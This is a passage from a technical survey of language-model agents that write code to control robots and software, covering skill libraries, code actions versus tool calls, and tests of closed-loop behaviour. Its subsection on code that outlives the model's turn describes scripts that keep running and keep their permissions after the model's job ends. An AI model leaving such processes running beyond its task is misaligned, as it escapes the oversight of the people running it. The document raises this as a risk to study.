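The search by Elmaaroufi and colleagues cost $2,821 for seven tasks. In the comparison with RACaP, running CaP-X with a model in the loop cost $0.68 per episode. At that price, $2,821 would pay for about 4,100 episodes. This is only a rough guide because the benchmarks and models differ, but it suggests that developing a fixed program in advance is not worth the money for a task the robot will do only a few times.

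### What stays specific to the task

A frozen program can adapt to changes in the quantities it was written to measure. The air-fryer program estimates the fryer's position, the direction of its handle and how far the drawer has opened. The fryer's radius, height and handle dimensions are constants from the agent's first attempt, so a fryer of a different size would need new ones. When the operator moved the fryer by up to 7 cm and turned it by up to 18 degrees, the program worked unattended in every new placement but one.

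Some changes also break the program's logic. In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to find a cube hidden under one of several cups. The program was written to detect someone lowering a cup over the cube. When the operator instead dropped the cube into an upright cup and turned the cup over, the program detected no cup covering the cube and stopped. The agent added a detector for cubes inside upright cups and kept the existing code for tracking and lifting the cups.

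LIBERO-PRO is a broader test of how well programs work when layouts change. Huang and colleagues' programs scored 98.5% on the original tasks and 76.0% when objects had swapped places. Up to five more practice episodes on swapped layouts raised the second score to 84.4%. Elmaaroufi and colleagues developed their programs on the original tasks and tested them on a harder set that changed the instructions as well as the layouts. Their programs scored 45.0% on this set, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0.

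Telling the agent in advance what will vary can help. Wang and colleagues first asked agents for programs that would succeed in hidden tests, then gave them the exact ranges of positions and rotations and let them continue. Success on stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86%, and results improved in all five groups of RoboDojo tasks. The extra development time must account for some of the improvement, and one block-swapping program got worse.

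Code from earlier tasks can make new ones easier to learn, but only if the code is good. Kuroki and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write programs for nine further kitchen tasks, with five demonstrations and normally one revision each. The model averaged 45.2% with no earlier programs to consult, 41.5% with the first versions from the four original tasks, and 57.0% with the selected versions. The selected versions beat the first versions in all three repetitions of the experiment. Their advantage over no earlier programs is less certain, because the averages varied by about 8 to 10 points between repetitions. For turning the microwave off, the selected versions led to a lower score than the first versions (60% against 77%), perhaps because the selected code had become too specialised.

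Programs developed this way may still need a model when they run. Some of Huang and colleagues' programs call a vision-language model to identify objects, and others return control to the agent when a check fails. Only one of their reported results on six long household tasks came from a program running without the agent. Their robot fitted pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance, but the agent directed it throughout.

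Wang and colleagues met the same limit with an Ethernet plug. Seven of their eight real tasks ended with a program that ran without the agent, but after ten days of development the plug program still had not succeeded on its own, failing all four recorded attempts. When GPT-6 Astra assessed the situation between programmed motions and chose what to do next, the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts. If the program alone had the same success rate, the probability of four failures in a row would be about 3%. In one successful run, the checks and decisions between motions, including some by people, took 221 of the 503 seconds.

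## Storing programs as reusable skills, in Minecraft and on robots

A skill library stores tested programs or functions that later programs can call or copy for other tasks. The RoboDojo controllers in the previous section share a library. Kuroki and colleagues' kitchen programs served the same purpose when the model read them before writing new ones. Many libraries follow the design of Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft.

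### How Voyager fills its library

Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, and better tools let them mine better materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 explore the game by writing JavaScript functions. These functions call Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character. One cycle amounts to this:

```
task = propose_task(state, completed, failed)
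for attempt in range(4):
    skills = retrieve(task, messages)
    code = write_code(task, skills, last_attempt)
    state, messages, errors = run(code)
    success, advice = judge(task, state)
    if success:
        library.add(describe(code), code)
        break
```

GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory and surroundings, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe. It then writes a function for the task, and the harness runs the function. If the function fails, the harness returns any error to GPT-4, along with messages such as that a stick needs two more planks. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which the game doesn't have, the error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.

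A separate GPT-4 call uses the resulting game state to check whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, suggests a fix. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.

When the judge accepts a function, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general approach, and the harness retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match that approach. In a test with 309 queries, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time.

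### What the library contributed

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of code writing, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It made wooden tools after an average of 6 rounds and iron tools after 21, while AutoGPT, the best of the others, took 92 and 135 rounds. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, and it did so in one of three runs.

The other agents were designed for text tasks, and their only instruction was to explore and collect as many items as possible. One of them, ReAct, found between two and four items per run. Much of Voyager's lead came from how it chose tasks and checked whether they were complete. Assigning tasks in a random order cut the number of items it found by 93%, and removing the completion check cut it by 73%.

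To test the library itself, Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the number of successes and the average number of rounds they took.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 (19 rounds) | 2 (36) | 1 (39) |
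| Golden sword | 3 (18) | 3 (30) | 1 (30) |
| Lava bucket | 3 (21) | 3 (27) | 0 |
| Compass | 3 (18) | 3 (26) | 2 (30) |

The library mainly saved time. Without it, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but took more rounds. AutoGPT gained more from the library, going from no successes to four. In long exploration runs, Voyager's discoveries levelled off without the library.

### One stored skill

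The paper prints several stored skills. One of them, shortened here, catches five fish:

```
async function catchFiveFishSafely(bot) {
  let rod = findItem("fishing_rod");
  if (!rod) { await craftFishingRod(bot); rod = findItem("fishing_rod"); }  // 1
  let water;
  while (!water)                                                            // 2
    water = await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, () => nearby("water"));
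  await bot.pathfinder.goto(nextTo(water));                                 // 3
  await bot.lookAt(water.position);
  await bot.equip(rod, "hand");
  for (let i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    try { await bot.fish(); }                                               // 4
    catch (error) {
      if (error.message === "Fishing cancelled") i--;                       // 5
      else throw error;                                                     // 6
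    }
  }
}
```

Some of its feedback loops run inside the primitives. At line 3, Mineflayer's pathfinder works out a route and steers the character along it. At line 4, `bot.fish` waits for a catch before it returns. `exploreUntil` keeps the character walking for up to 60 seconds and checks for water every second, using a test the skill supplies. Digging works similarly in other skills, where `mineBlock` finds matching blocks and a Mineflayer plug-in collects them one by one.

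The skill's own code adds two more feedback loops. Line 2 starts another search if the last one found no water, and line 5 repeats a cancelled cast. Neither loop has a limit, although GPT-4's prompt prohibited infinite loops. If a monster knocks the character away from the water, the program doesn't move the character back, because line 3 is outside the fishing loop. Despite its name, the skill never checks the character's health or looks for danger.

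Line 1 conditionally calls another function to make a rod. Line 6 passes any other error back to the harness, and during learning GPT-4 could then rewrite the code for its next attempt. The skill is therefore closed-loop for finding water and repeating casts, but relies on the model for problems its code doesn't cover.

### What exact game state removes

Mineflayer gives programs access to privileged state. A search returns the exact type and position of a matching block up to 32 blocks away, even if it is buried in rock. The inventory gives exact item counts, and an item in the character's hand never slips. If the character died, the harness revived it nearby with its inventory intact.

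This leaves out most of the problems that make robot programs fail. Voyager's errors often involved the game's rules, such as using cobblestone as fuel, and a line of text can describe such an error completely. On a robot, measurement alone can make a large difference. The success rate of Hu and colleagues' code was 20 percentage points higher with exact positions than with its own estimates.

Knowing the game's exact state also makes it easier to judge whether a task succeeded. GPT-4 was instructed to avoid tasks such as placing torches, because the judge could not verify them without seeing the screen. A robot often has to judge results like these from images.

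### Minecraft after Voyager

An agent that starts with a large skill library can complete hard tasks reliably. *Odyssey* (2024) gave its agent an open-world skill library and reported that the agent obtained a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of trials and within ten minutes in 92.5%. Voyager's single success with diamond tools is not directly comparable, because Voyager had to build its library from scratch. Odyssey's agent could also outperform Voyager on planning tasks when it used MineMA-8B, a small model fine-tuned for Minecraft.

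*VoyagerVision* (2025) builds on Voyager to study what images add. Voyager received only text, so it needed a person to comment on the shape of its buildings or divide the work into steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a portal.

It is unclear whether code is still the preferred form for Minecraft agents. Code works well when an interface such as Mineflayer provides the game's state and ready-made movements. Other agents, such as VPT, which learned from videos, play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not compare Voyager with these agents because those agents also have to solve perception and motor control, which Mineflayer handles for Voyager. Voyager's results therefore provide little evidence about whether code would be better for playing from the screen.

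### Robot libraries

Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, find that researchers use the word "skill" in at least five senses. The robot maker Unitree runs a store where owners can download motions for their robots, but each of these skills is a fixed recording, or in this report's terms, an open-loop plan.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, stores lessons from debugging. It assigns a coding agent to each task and records every primitive call, including its inputs, its result and images from before and after. In one simulated task, a robot found a radio but could not reach it. The record showed that perception had worked but the path planner had repeatedly returned errors, because the target position was too close to a table. The agent changed the program to try approaches from other directions.

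ASPIRE saved this repair as a note. Its notes describe the signs of a failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. A later agent reads the note and writes its own version of the code, whereas Voyager's programs can call a stored function directly. Notes are easier to adapt to another robot, but each new version can introduce mistakes.

If debugging stalls, ASPIRE searches more widely. The agent writes several programs based on the three best so far and their failures, tests them all and repeats. Jena and colleagues count ASPIRE among the few systems that combine revision from feedback, memory across tasks and this kind of search.

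With Claude Opus 4.6, programs written without debugging succeeded in 14% of tests on three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. Debugging with records and a library raised this to 62%, and search raised it to 72%. CaP-Agent0 scored 18% on the same tasks, but ASPIRE had practised each task on 15 other layouts. Lu and colleagues credit the records for the first rise, but those runs also used the library, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

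A better test varied only the library. Agents read notes from 0 to 90 earlier tasks, then wrote one program for each new, longer task, without debugging it.

| Earlier tasks in the library | New positions | New instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

Notes from simulation also helped on a real two-armed robot of a different type. Lu and colleagues chose one note for each of three tasks and had GPT-5.5 develop programs with and without it. They counted tokens up to the first success, or to the end of the budget if there was none.

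| Task | Success without note | Success with note | Tokens without note | Tokens with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

Each condition had only one development run, so luck could account for part of these gains. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra chose each action itself and kept notes while solving a Rubik's Cube with real robot arms. The time per turn fell from 17 minutes in the first episode to 3 minutes in the third. All three episodes took place in one session, so the model could draw on the earlier conversation as well as its notes.

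### Libraries and stronger models

The choice of language model can affect success more than the skill library does. Newer Claude models raised ASPIRE's success rate at fitting a nut over a peg from 9% to as much as 100%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99%.

Lu and colleagues tested these stronger models on the same ten LIBERO-PRO tasks in two sets of runs, both without search. The library started empty in one set, while agents carried notes from task to task in the other. Comparing the two sets suggests what a library still adds for these models.

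| Model | Success, empty at start | Success, notes carried over | Cost per task, empty at start | Cost per task, notes carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 97.0% | $60 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 97.0% | $18 | $13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 97.0% | $35 | $14 |

The success rates changed little, but the cost fell by 27% to 61%. Lu and colleagues did not design the two sets as a matched comparison, so other differences may have affected the costs.

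*Embodied Skill Bench* found a similar saving with its library of VLAs, perception tools and written advice. Using only chosen skills made GPT-6 Astra much faster but lowered its success rate from 92% to 61%.

The restriction seems to have caused most of Astra's loss. When it could use, edit or ignore the skills and still control the arm directly, it succeeded in 85 of 100 tasks. It also used 14% fewer tokens than with direct control alone. The remaining gap of seven tasks could be due to chance.

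Choosing skills by the similarity of their descriptions to the task worked poorly here. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63% of tasks when it selected skills by reading the library, compared with 42% when the harness selected them by embedding and 36% by keyword. In seven tasks, the embedding method retrieved only advice or perception tools, which can be relevant to a task but can't carry it out, and the agent never moved the robot.

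A fixed set of ten skills, copied from the Harness VLA system, did better still, at 77%. These skills were designed to work together. One moves the gripper near an object, another grasps it, and others lift and place it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's own selection included a VLA that handled a bowl when told to move a wine bottle. With the fixed set, the agent positioned the gripper above the bottle before calling a VLA, closed the fingers itself when the first grasp failed, and completed the task. The fixed set took 14 minutes per task, compared with 4 for the agent's own selection.

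### How faulty skills get in

A judge can accept a skill that doesn't work. In one worked example in Voyager's prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the character killed a zombie, but the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. The judge also made the opposite mistake when it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

Even a correct judgment may show only that a skill worked from one starting state. Voyager's published function for making wooden planks contains a bug of this kind:

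```
const log = logNames.find(name => inInventory(name));
if (!log) await mineWoodLog(bot);
const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];
await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);
```

If the inventory has no logs, the second line mines one, but `log` stays empty. The third line then finds no matching plank, and the crafting call fails. A second call works because the inventory now contains a log. Voyager doesn't reset the game between attempts, so the function may have passed by using a log left over from a failed attempt. Or the inventory may have contained logs from the start, so the faulty branch never ran.

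Robot skills can depend on their starting state in the same way, as the VLA skills in the household tasks described earlier did.

Code can also fit the practice layouts too closely. In ASPIRE's search for a program to put a bowl on a plate, the program that did best on the practice layouts in each round scored 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% on new layouts. For another bowl task, the final selection step kept a program that succeeded in 8% of tests and rejected one that succeeded in 84%. Even with only 15 validation layouts, chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large error. The validation layouts may have differed from the test layouts, or the selection step may not have worked as intended.

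Success on a particular task can also fall as notes are added. On a task with soup and tomato sauce, it was 78% with no notes, 68% with notes from 25 tasks, 2% with notes from 50 and 70% with notes from 90. Each figure comes from a single program, so a harmful note is only one possible cause of the drop. ASPIRE's programs for another task scored 0%, 100% and 0% in three separate runs, even though no notes were carried over between them.

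### Acceptance and regression tests

An acceptance test decides whether a skill enters the library. Suppose half of all candidate skills are faulty and fail every time. If the judge misses a failure with probability $m$ and rejects a success with probability $r$, the share of faulty skills among those that pass $n$ independent trials is

$$\frac{m^n}{m^n + (1-r)^n}.$$

With Guardian's error rates from earlier ($m = 0.24$ and $r = 0.09$), 21% of accepted skills are faulty after one trial, 6.5% after two, and 1.8% after three. The improvement is smaller if the judge keeps making the same mistake, which is likely when every trial starts from the same scene.

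Voyager accepts a function after one judged success. ASPIRE gives each proposed note to a fresh agent, which must use it to solve the original task on several layouts. This guards against repairs that worked only because of something else in the first agent's program, but doesn't test whether the note helps with other tasks. ASPIRE also checks for forbidden functions and records where each note came from.

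Simulator checks can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the failed episodes in OpenRUA's analysis involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. A library that relies on such checks could reject good skills.

ASPIRE doesn't retest its notes as the library grows, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some may become outdated or misleading. Once the library is complete, the system does rerun early tasks with low scores. With Opus 5, rerunning five such tasks raised the average across all twenty from 74.6% to 82.2%. The agents also had more time to debug, so the larger library may not account for the whole gain. Because the system reran only low-scoring tasks, it didn't test whether new notes would make successful programs worse.

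Li and colleagues call for a physical counterpart to continuous integration, the practice of rerunning software tests after every change. In simulation, this mainly takes computing time. On a real robot, testing 90 skills ten times each, at two minutes per trial, would take 30 hours. A skill whose success rate had fallen from 95% to 70% would still pass at least nine of its ten trials about 15% of the time.

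## Using code as the action format of software agents

A software agent can also write a single-use program, called a code action, as one step of a longer job. The model writes a short block of Python, an interpreter runs it, and the harness returns the printed output, or the error message if the block crashed. The model reads this and writes the next block.

The usual alternative to code is a structured tool call, in which the model names one function, fills in its arguments and waits for the result. Li and colleagues don't count a tool call as a program, because the harness executes it immediately and nothing remains to specify later behaviour.

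### Forty accounts, two ways

Suppose an agent must check forty customer accounts and send a reminder to everyone whose payment is more than 30 days late, and seven customers are. With one tool call per turn, the model looks up forty accounts, sends seven reminders and writes a closing message, which takes 48 model calls. With a code action, it might write:

```
sent, failed = [], []
for a in accounts:
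    try:
        record = get_account(a)
    except ToolError:
        failed.append(a)               # decision 1: skip it and carry on
        continue
    if record["days_overdue"] > 30:    # decision 2: who gets a reminder
        send_reminder(a)
        sent.append(a)
print("sent:", sent, "failed:", failed)
```

An agent that writes one block of code to run tools 47 times needs only two model calls, one to write the block and one to read its output and reply. Because the number of model calls can differ from the number of tool runs, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), whose agent can run scripts, counts model requests and robot calls separately.

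The gap in model calls is smaller if the harness accepts several tool calls per turn. The model could then request all forty lookups at once, send the seven reminders in the next turn and finish in the third. All forty records would still enter its context, though. Looking them up one at a time costs far more, because the model processes the earlier records again at every call. At 500 tokens per record, that adds up to

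$$500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 40) = 410{,}000$$

tokens by the time it has read the last one. With the code action, the model reads only the two printed lists.

The drawback of this saving is that the model wrote both of the marked rules but does not read the individual cases in which the code applies them. If one record includes a note that the customer disputes the bill, a model reading it would probably hold back the reminder, but the code checks only one number and sends the reminder. In the terms of the first section, the block is closed-loop for the records, because it reads each one just before acting, but open-loop for the reminders, because it never checks whether they arrived.

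A crash can also leave the job half done. If `send_reminder` raises an error on the fifth customer, the first four have already received a reminder, and rerunning the block would send them another. If the interpreter keeps its variables between blocks, the next block can skip the customers recorded in `sent`.

### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed CodeAct, which uses Python as a general action format for agents, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Robot programs and Voyager had already acted through code, and TaskWeaver, a 2023 software agent, took a similar approach. In CodeAct, every action is a block of Python, and its output or error message becomes the model's next observation. The model can import ordinary Python packages and call the tools supplied for the task.

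"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" reports two experiments on 17 models. In the first, the models had to make a single tool call, written as Python, as JSON (a standard format for structured data) or as text in a fixed format. Loops and variables could not help with a single call. For most models, code did about as well as the other formats or better, but the November 2023 version of GPT-4 made 82.7% of calls correctly in JSON and 76.7% in Python.

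The second experiment used 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. The same GPT-4 model solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. The paper's headline gain of up to 20 percentage points comes from this result, although one GPT-3.5 model gained slightly more. Code gave the best result for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4 had done better with JSON on single calls, so its gain here probably came from combining calls rather than from being more familiar with Python.

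The turn limit may also have favored code. A run ended at the first correct answer or after ten turns, so every failed run used all ten. The published averages imply that GPT-4's successful runs took about 4.0 turns with code and 5.4 with JSON. Some of the failed JSON runs might have succeeded with more turns.

### Code actions in products

In 2025, Cloudflare's Code Mode and an Anthropic engineering post applied the idea to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside software. The model writes code that calls the tools, and intermediate results stay out of its context. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer developers a version of this as "programmatic tool calling".

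Anthropic's guide *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature in which Claude writes Python that runs in an isolated container. When the code calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result. Claude sees only the final output. In the guide's example, the code checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns those over budget, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes of data to a few lines.

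Anthropic's tests suggest that the main benefit is now lower cost. With a project-management agent that had 75 tools, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which each turn needs only one or two calls in sequence, scores also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8%. In web research, however, the feature improved performance by an average of 11% while using 24% fewer input tokens.

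OpenAI released its version of programmatic tool calling with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to the blog post *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026). OpenAI's official guide, also titled *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends code when the steps are predictable and the program can condense the results. It recommends direct calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model, and makes them the default for actions that change something or need approval.

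For the forty accounts, a program would look up the records and return the seven late ones with their notes. The model would then send the reminders through direct calls. If it can send all seven at once, this takes three model calls instead of two, but the disputed bill appears in the model's input before any reminder goes out.

Programs that work through a screen are more restricted. In Anthropic's version, a tool called from code can return only text, and Claude can't call the computer-use and browser toolsets from code. The model itself therefore has to look at the screen between actions.

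### The same comparison on robots

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on simulated robots. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra and the same primitives, including VLAs. The code version, PyRUA-Lean, keeps its variables and functions from one code block to the next. Each agent attempted each of 700 task instances once, with at most 40 model calls per episode, or 100 for the multi-step kitchen tasks. The last two columns give the average number of model calls on instances that both agents solved.

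| Tasks | Success, tool calls | Success, code | Model calls, tool calls | Model calls, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 83.0% | 94.0% | 21.4 | 8.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 60.0% | 69.2% | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| Kitchen, single-step | 78.9% | 86.7% | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Kitchen, multi-step | 34.4% | 39.4% | 28.4 | 14.9 |
| All | 63.1% | 71.7% | 17.0 | 8.7 |

The code agent solved 96 instances that the tool-calling agent did not, and the reverse was true for 36. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent had run out of model calls. Without those 52, the count would be 44 to 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding them all understates the code agent's advantage, since the tool-calling agent would not have solved every one with a larger budget. Still, much of the lead may come from fitting more work into each call. *JustRUA* (2026) found a similar effect when it let a model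 choose several moves per decision. Most of the gain came from six episodes that had previously used up their 100 decisions.

Si and colleagues read both runs for each of the other 44 instances. In about a quarter, the code agent had simply called the VLA and been luckier. In most of the rest, both agents met the same setback, such as a missed grasp. The tool-calling agent then tried the VLA again or gave up with most of its budget left, while the code agent wrote its own code to recover. In one episode, after both agents had dropped a moka pot, the code agent fitted a plane to the pot's lid, turned the pot upright and set it on the burner.

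The code agent wrote 11,145 blocks. On average, a block carried out 2.1 actions, compared with 0.65 per model call for the tool-calling agent. But 35% of the blocks executed one step and returned the result, much like a tool call. Only 19% contained an action that depended on an earlier result in the same block, and 14% contained a loop over motions. The model therefore responded to results mostly between blocks.

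Some blocks did contain feedback of their own. To lower a gripper safely, one defined a function that amounts to this:

```
def lower_guarded(arm, target_z):
    goal = position(arm)
    while goal.z > target_z + 0.001:
        before = position(arm)
        goal.z = max(target_z, goal.z - 0.008)    # 8 mm at a time
        result = move_to(arm, goal)
        after = position(arm)
        if (not result.reached
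                or after.z > before.z - 0.001     # no longer descending
                or sideways(after, goal) > 0.01): # drifted by over 1 cm
            break
```

With direct tool calls, each 8 mm step would have needed its own model call. Other code blocks, 8% of the total, reran a vision-language-action model (VLA), typically until the simulator reported that the task was complete. Both agents could read that report, which is privileged information that a real robot would not have, so a real robot would need its own success check.

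Code actions also work badly if the model doesn't wait for the output of one block before writing the next. Before training, the small open model Qwen3.5-4B typically wrote nine blocks per model call, so it wrote the later ones without the result of the first. Si and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 45 task instances, with success as the only reward. It then wrote one block per call, and its success rate on the other 655 instances rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. Training may have improved other behaviors as well.

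*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports a larger gap. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 of 60 episodes when it wrote code in PyRUA-Lean without a VLA, but in only 21 when it used direct tool calls. Much of the difference probably comes from the better primitives available to the code. With direct calls, the model judged positions from the images and commanded the hand, while with code it also had a segmentation model, functions for locating objects in 3D and an inverse-kinematics solver. The direct version handled placement reasonably well but completed only 1 of 24 episodes that involved putting objects in a bin, mostly because of poor grasping.

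### Large models that did better with tool calls

*ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner splits an instruction into subtasks, such as putting a lemon in the trash. An executor carries out each subtask, either by writing one Python program or by calling tools one at a time. Three of four large models scored higher with tool calls than with Python programs.

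| Model | Score, code | Score, tool calls | Time per task, code | Time per task, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.6% | 93.5% | 33 s | 83 s |
| GPT-5 | 90.7% | 85.2% | 146 s | 114 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3% | 85.2% | 70 s | 162 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 87.0% | 53 s | 117 s |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 84.3% | 14.8% | 25 s | 161 s |

Partly solved tasks received half credit. Claude and DeepSeek each scored higher with tool calls than with code, but only by half credit on one of the 54 tasks, so only Gemini clearly did better with tool calls. Small models such as Falcon did much better with code because they struggled to make several tool calls in a row.

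No robot moved in the scored runs, even in simulation. The software returned placeholder positions and accepted any correctly formatted command, and language models judged the resulting lists of actions. Because a grasp could never slip, the scores measure how often each format produced the right sequence of actions, not how well it handled physical errors.

### Why the results differ

The next table adds the earlier URAI result from Ge and colleagues, whose programs were written in advance. The ALRM row averages the four large models.

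| System | Tool calls | Code | Same tools in both? | When the model sees what its code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct (GPT-4) | 52% | 74% | Yes | After each block |
| PyRUA-Lean | 63% | 72% | Yes | After each block |
| SO-101 Bench | 35% | 67% | No | After each block |
| ALRM | 88% | 85% | Yes | After each subtask |
| URAI | 56% | 24% | Yes | Never |

Code performed better when the model could read the result of each block before writing another. It performed much worse in URAI, where the model could not do this. ALRM falls between these cases. An error in its code may cause the whole subtask to fail, whereas an executor that calls tools can correct a wrong object name and continue. ALRM's planner also passes on only one object at a time, so the code has little to loop over and loses most of the advantage it had with the forty accounts.

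The measured advantage of code also depends on the instructions given to the agents. On RoboTwin without a VLA, Si and colleagues' code agent led the tool-calling agent by 26 percentage points (68.8% against 42.8%) when both received a written operating guide. Without the guide, the lead shrank to 6 points, almost entirely because the tool-calling agent improved to 60.4%.

### Code that outlives the model's turn

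A code action normally ends before the model makes its next decision. An agent that can run shell commands can also start a script in the background and finish its turn while the script keeps running. A script to look after a web shop might read:

```
while True:
    if status("shop") != "healthy":
        restart("shop")
    sleep(60)
```

This script is itself a controller, because every minute it takes an observation and chooses whether to act, without calling a model. It also has a serious fault. If the shop needs 90 seconds to start, the script's health check fails after 60 seconds and the script restarts the shop repeatedly, so it never finishes starting. Storing the time of the last restart as part of the internal state $h_t$ in the formula would let the script wait long enough. A model might well detect the problem if it read the result of the first restart, but here it doesn't receive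 that result.

PyRUA-Lean documents a case of robot code continuing to run without the model. Its main experiments used OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, which stops waiting for a block of code after 300 seconds and reports a timeout to the model, but doesn't cancel the block. Any new block queues behind the old one, so the model can't use it to interrupt the old one. The old block runs until it finishes or crashes, the runtime finds that the task has succeeded (which it checks before each action), or a separate watchdog stops the episode after two hours. A long retry loop could therefore keep moving the robot well after the model had received the timeout message.

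Hosted products limit the ability of generated code to keep acting on its own. OpenAI's runtime can't start other processes and keeps no JavaScript state between programs. Anthropic's container can be reused across requests, but code that calls a developer's tool has to wait for the developer's application to respond, and the call times out after about four minutes. If the application stops responding, a loop in the container can no longer act through those tools.

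In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the software that developers put around a model from the code that agents create, run and keep for themselves, which they describe as relatively underexplored. A standing script is the second kind, though it may contain the same lines as a code block. A block's output returns to the model, which can respond to it, while a standing script may write to a log that nobody reads. The script can also keep using its original permissions after the job that justified them is over, unless it has a stopping rule or someone ends it.

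## Testing whether a program controls or only carries out a plan

A script that keeps acting after its model has finished must respond to changes without the model's help. Inspecting the code gives only a first idea of how it will respond, because a program can take a measurement and ignore it, or contain a check that never triggers. Five tests reveal more, and they are easiest to run in simulation, where a tester can repeat an episode and change one thing.

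1. Trace each sensor value that the program reads after its first movement, and see whether it reaches a motion command, a branch or a loop condition.
2. Disturb the scene during the run, and compare the commands with those of an undisturbed run.
3. Give the program old readings in place of live ones, and see whether its commands change.
4. Count the calls to a language model between the disturbance and the response.
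5. Compare the program's reaction time with how fast the task changes.

### A drawer program under test

The program below opens a drawer. Its pulling loop is based on one that Claude Opus 5 wrote in OpenRUA, Chu and colleagues' system that gives an agent only the robot's standard software interface. The rest is simplified.

```
handle = locate("drawer handle")             # 1
move_to(handle)                              # 2
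close_gripper()                              # 3
start = last = hand_position()               # 4
for i in range(20):                          # 5
    pull(speed=0.02, seconds=1)              # 6   2 cm per pull
    now = hand_position()                    # 7
    print("force:", wrist_force())           # 8
    if finger_gap() < 0.008: break           # 9   lost the handle
    if distance(now, last) < 0.001: break    # 10  no longer moving
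    if distance(now, start) > 0.15: break    # 11  open far enough
    last = now                               # 12
```

In the trace, the handle's position reaches a motion command in line 2, but the program measures it before the first movement, so the approach is look-then-move. During the pull, the finger gap and the hand's position reach the branches in lines 9 to 11, which determine when the pull stops. The force reading reaches only `print`, so it can't affect the run. No reading changes the speed or direction of the pull.

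Now suppose someone slides the cabinet 5 cm sideways while the hand is approaching. The hand goes to the old position and closes without gripping anything. After one pull, line 9 ends the program because the fingers are almost shut. If the drawer jams instead, line 10 ends it. The program responds to both disturbances by stopping, so the drawer stays closed unless the model intervenes. In the original episode, the first grasp also missed, leaving a gap of about 1.9 mm between the fingers, and the model chose a new target and ran a new program.

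Comparing the program's commands is a better test than comparing success rates, because a wide gripper may still catch a block that someone has nudged by a centimetre, even if the program never checked the block's position again. Repeating the disturbance also helps, because a conditional plan may have a branch for the first slip and none for the second.

With every reading frozen at its value just after the grasp, line 10 detects no movement and ends the program after one pull instead of eight, so the live readings do affect the run. Freezing one reading at a time can expose a weak point. If only the finger gap is frozen and the handle slips out, the hand keeps moving through the air until line 11 detects 15 cm of movement and the program ends as if the drawer were open. Line 11 measures only the hand's movement, so the gap check is the only protection against this mistake. Freezing readings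 on a real robot can be dangerous, since a loop that waits for the force to rise may keep pushing.

Freezing sensor readings also helps to show whether the program or one of its primitives is correcting the robot's movement. The tester freezes only the readings that the program receives, while a primitive such as a motor controller or a vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps receiving live ones. If the robot still follows a moving block, the primitive is probably making the correction.

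The drawer program calls no language model while it runs, so its own code determines when it stops. But counting model calls is of little use without the disturbance test, because open-loop plans and the frozen programs of Kuroki and colleagues both make no calls during a run, and only the frozen programs respond to new observations.

| Do the commands change after the disturbance? | Does the model run first? | Do they still change with frozen readings? | Source of the correction |
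|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | None |
| Yes | Yes | – | Probably the model |
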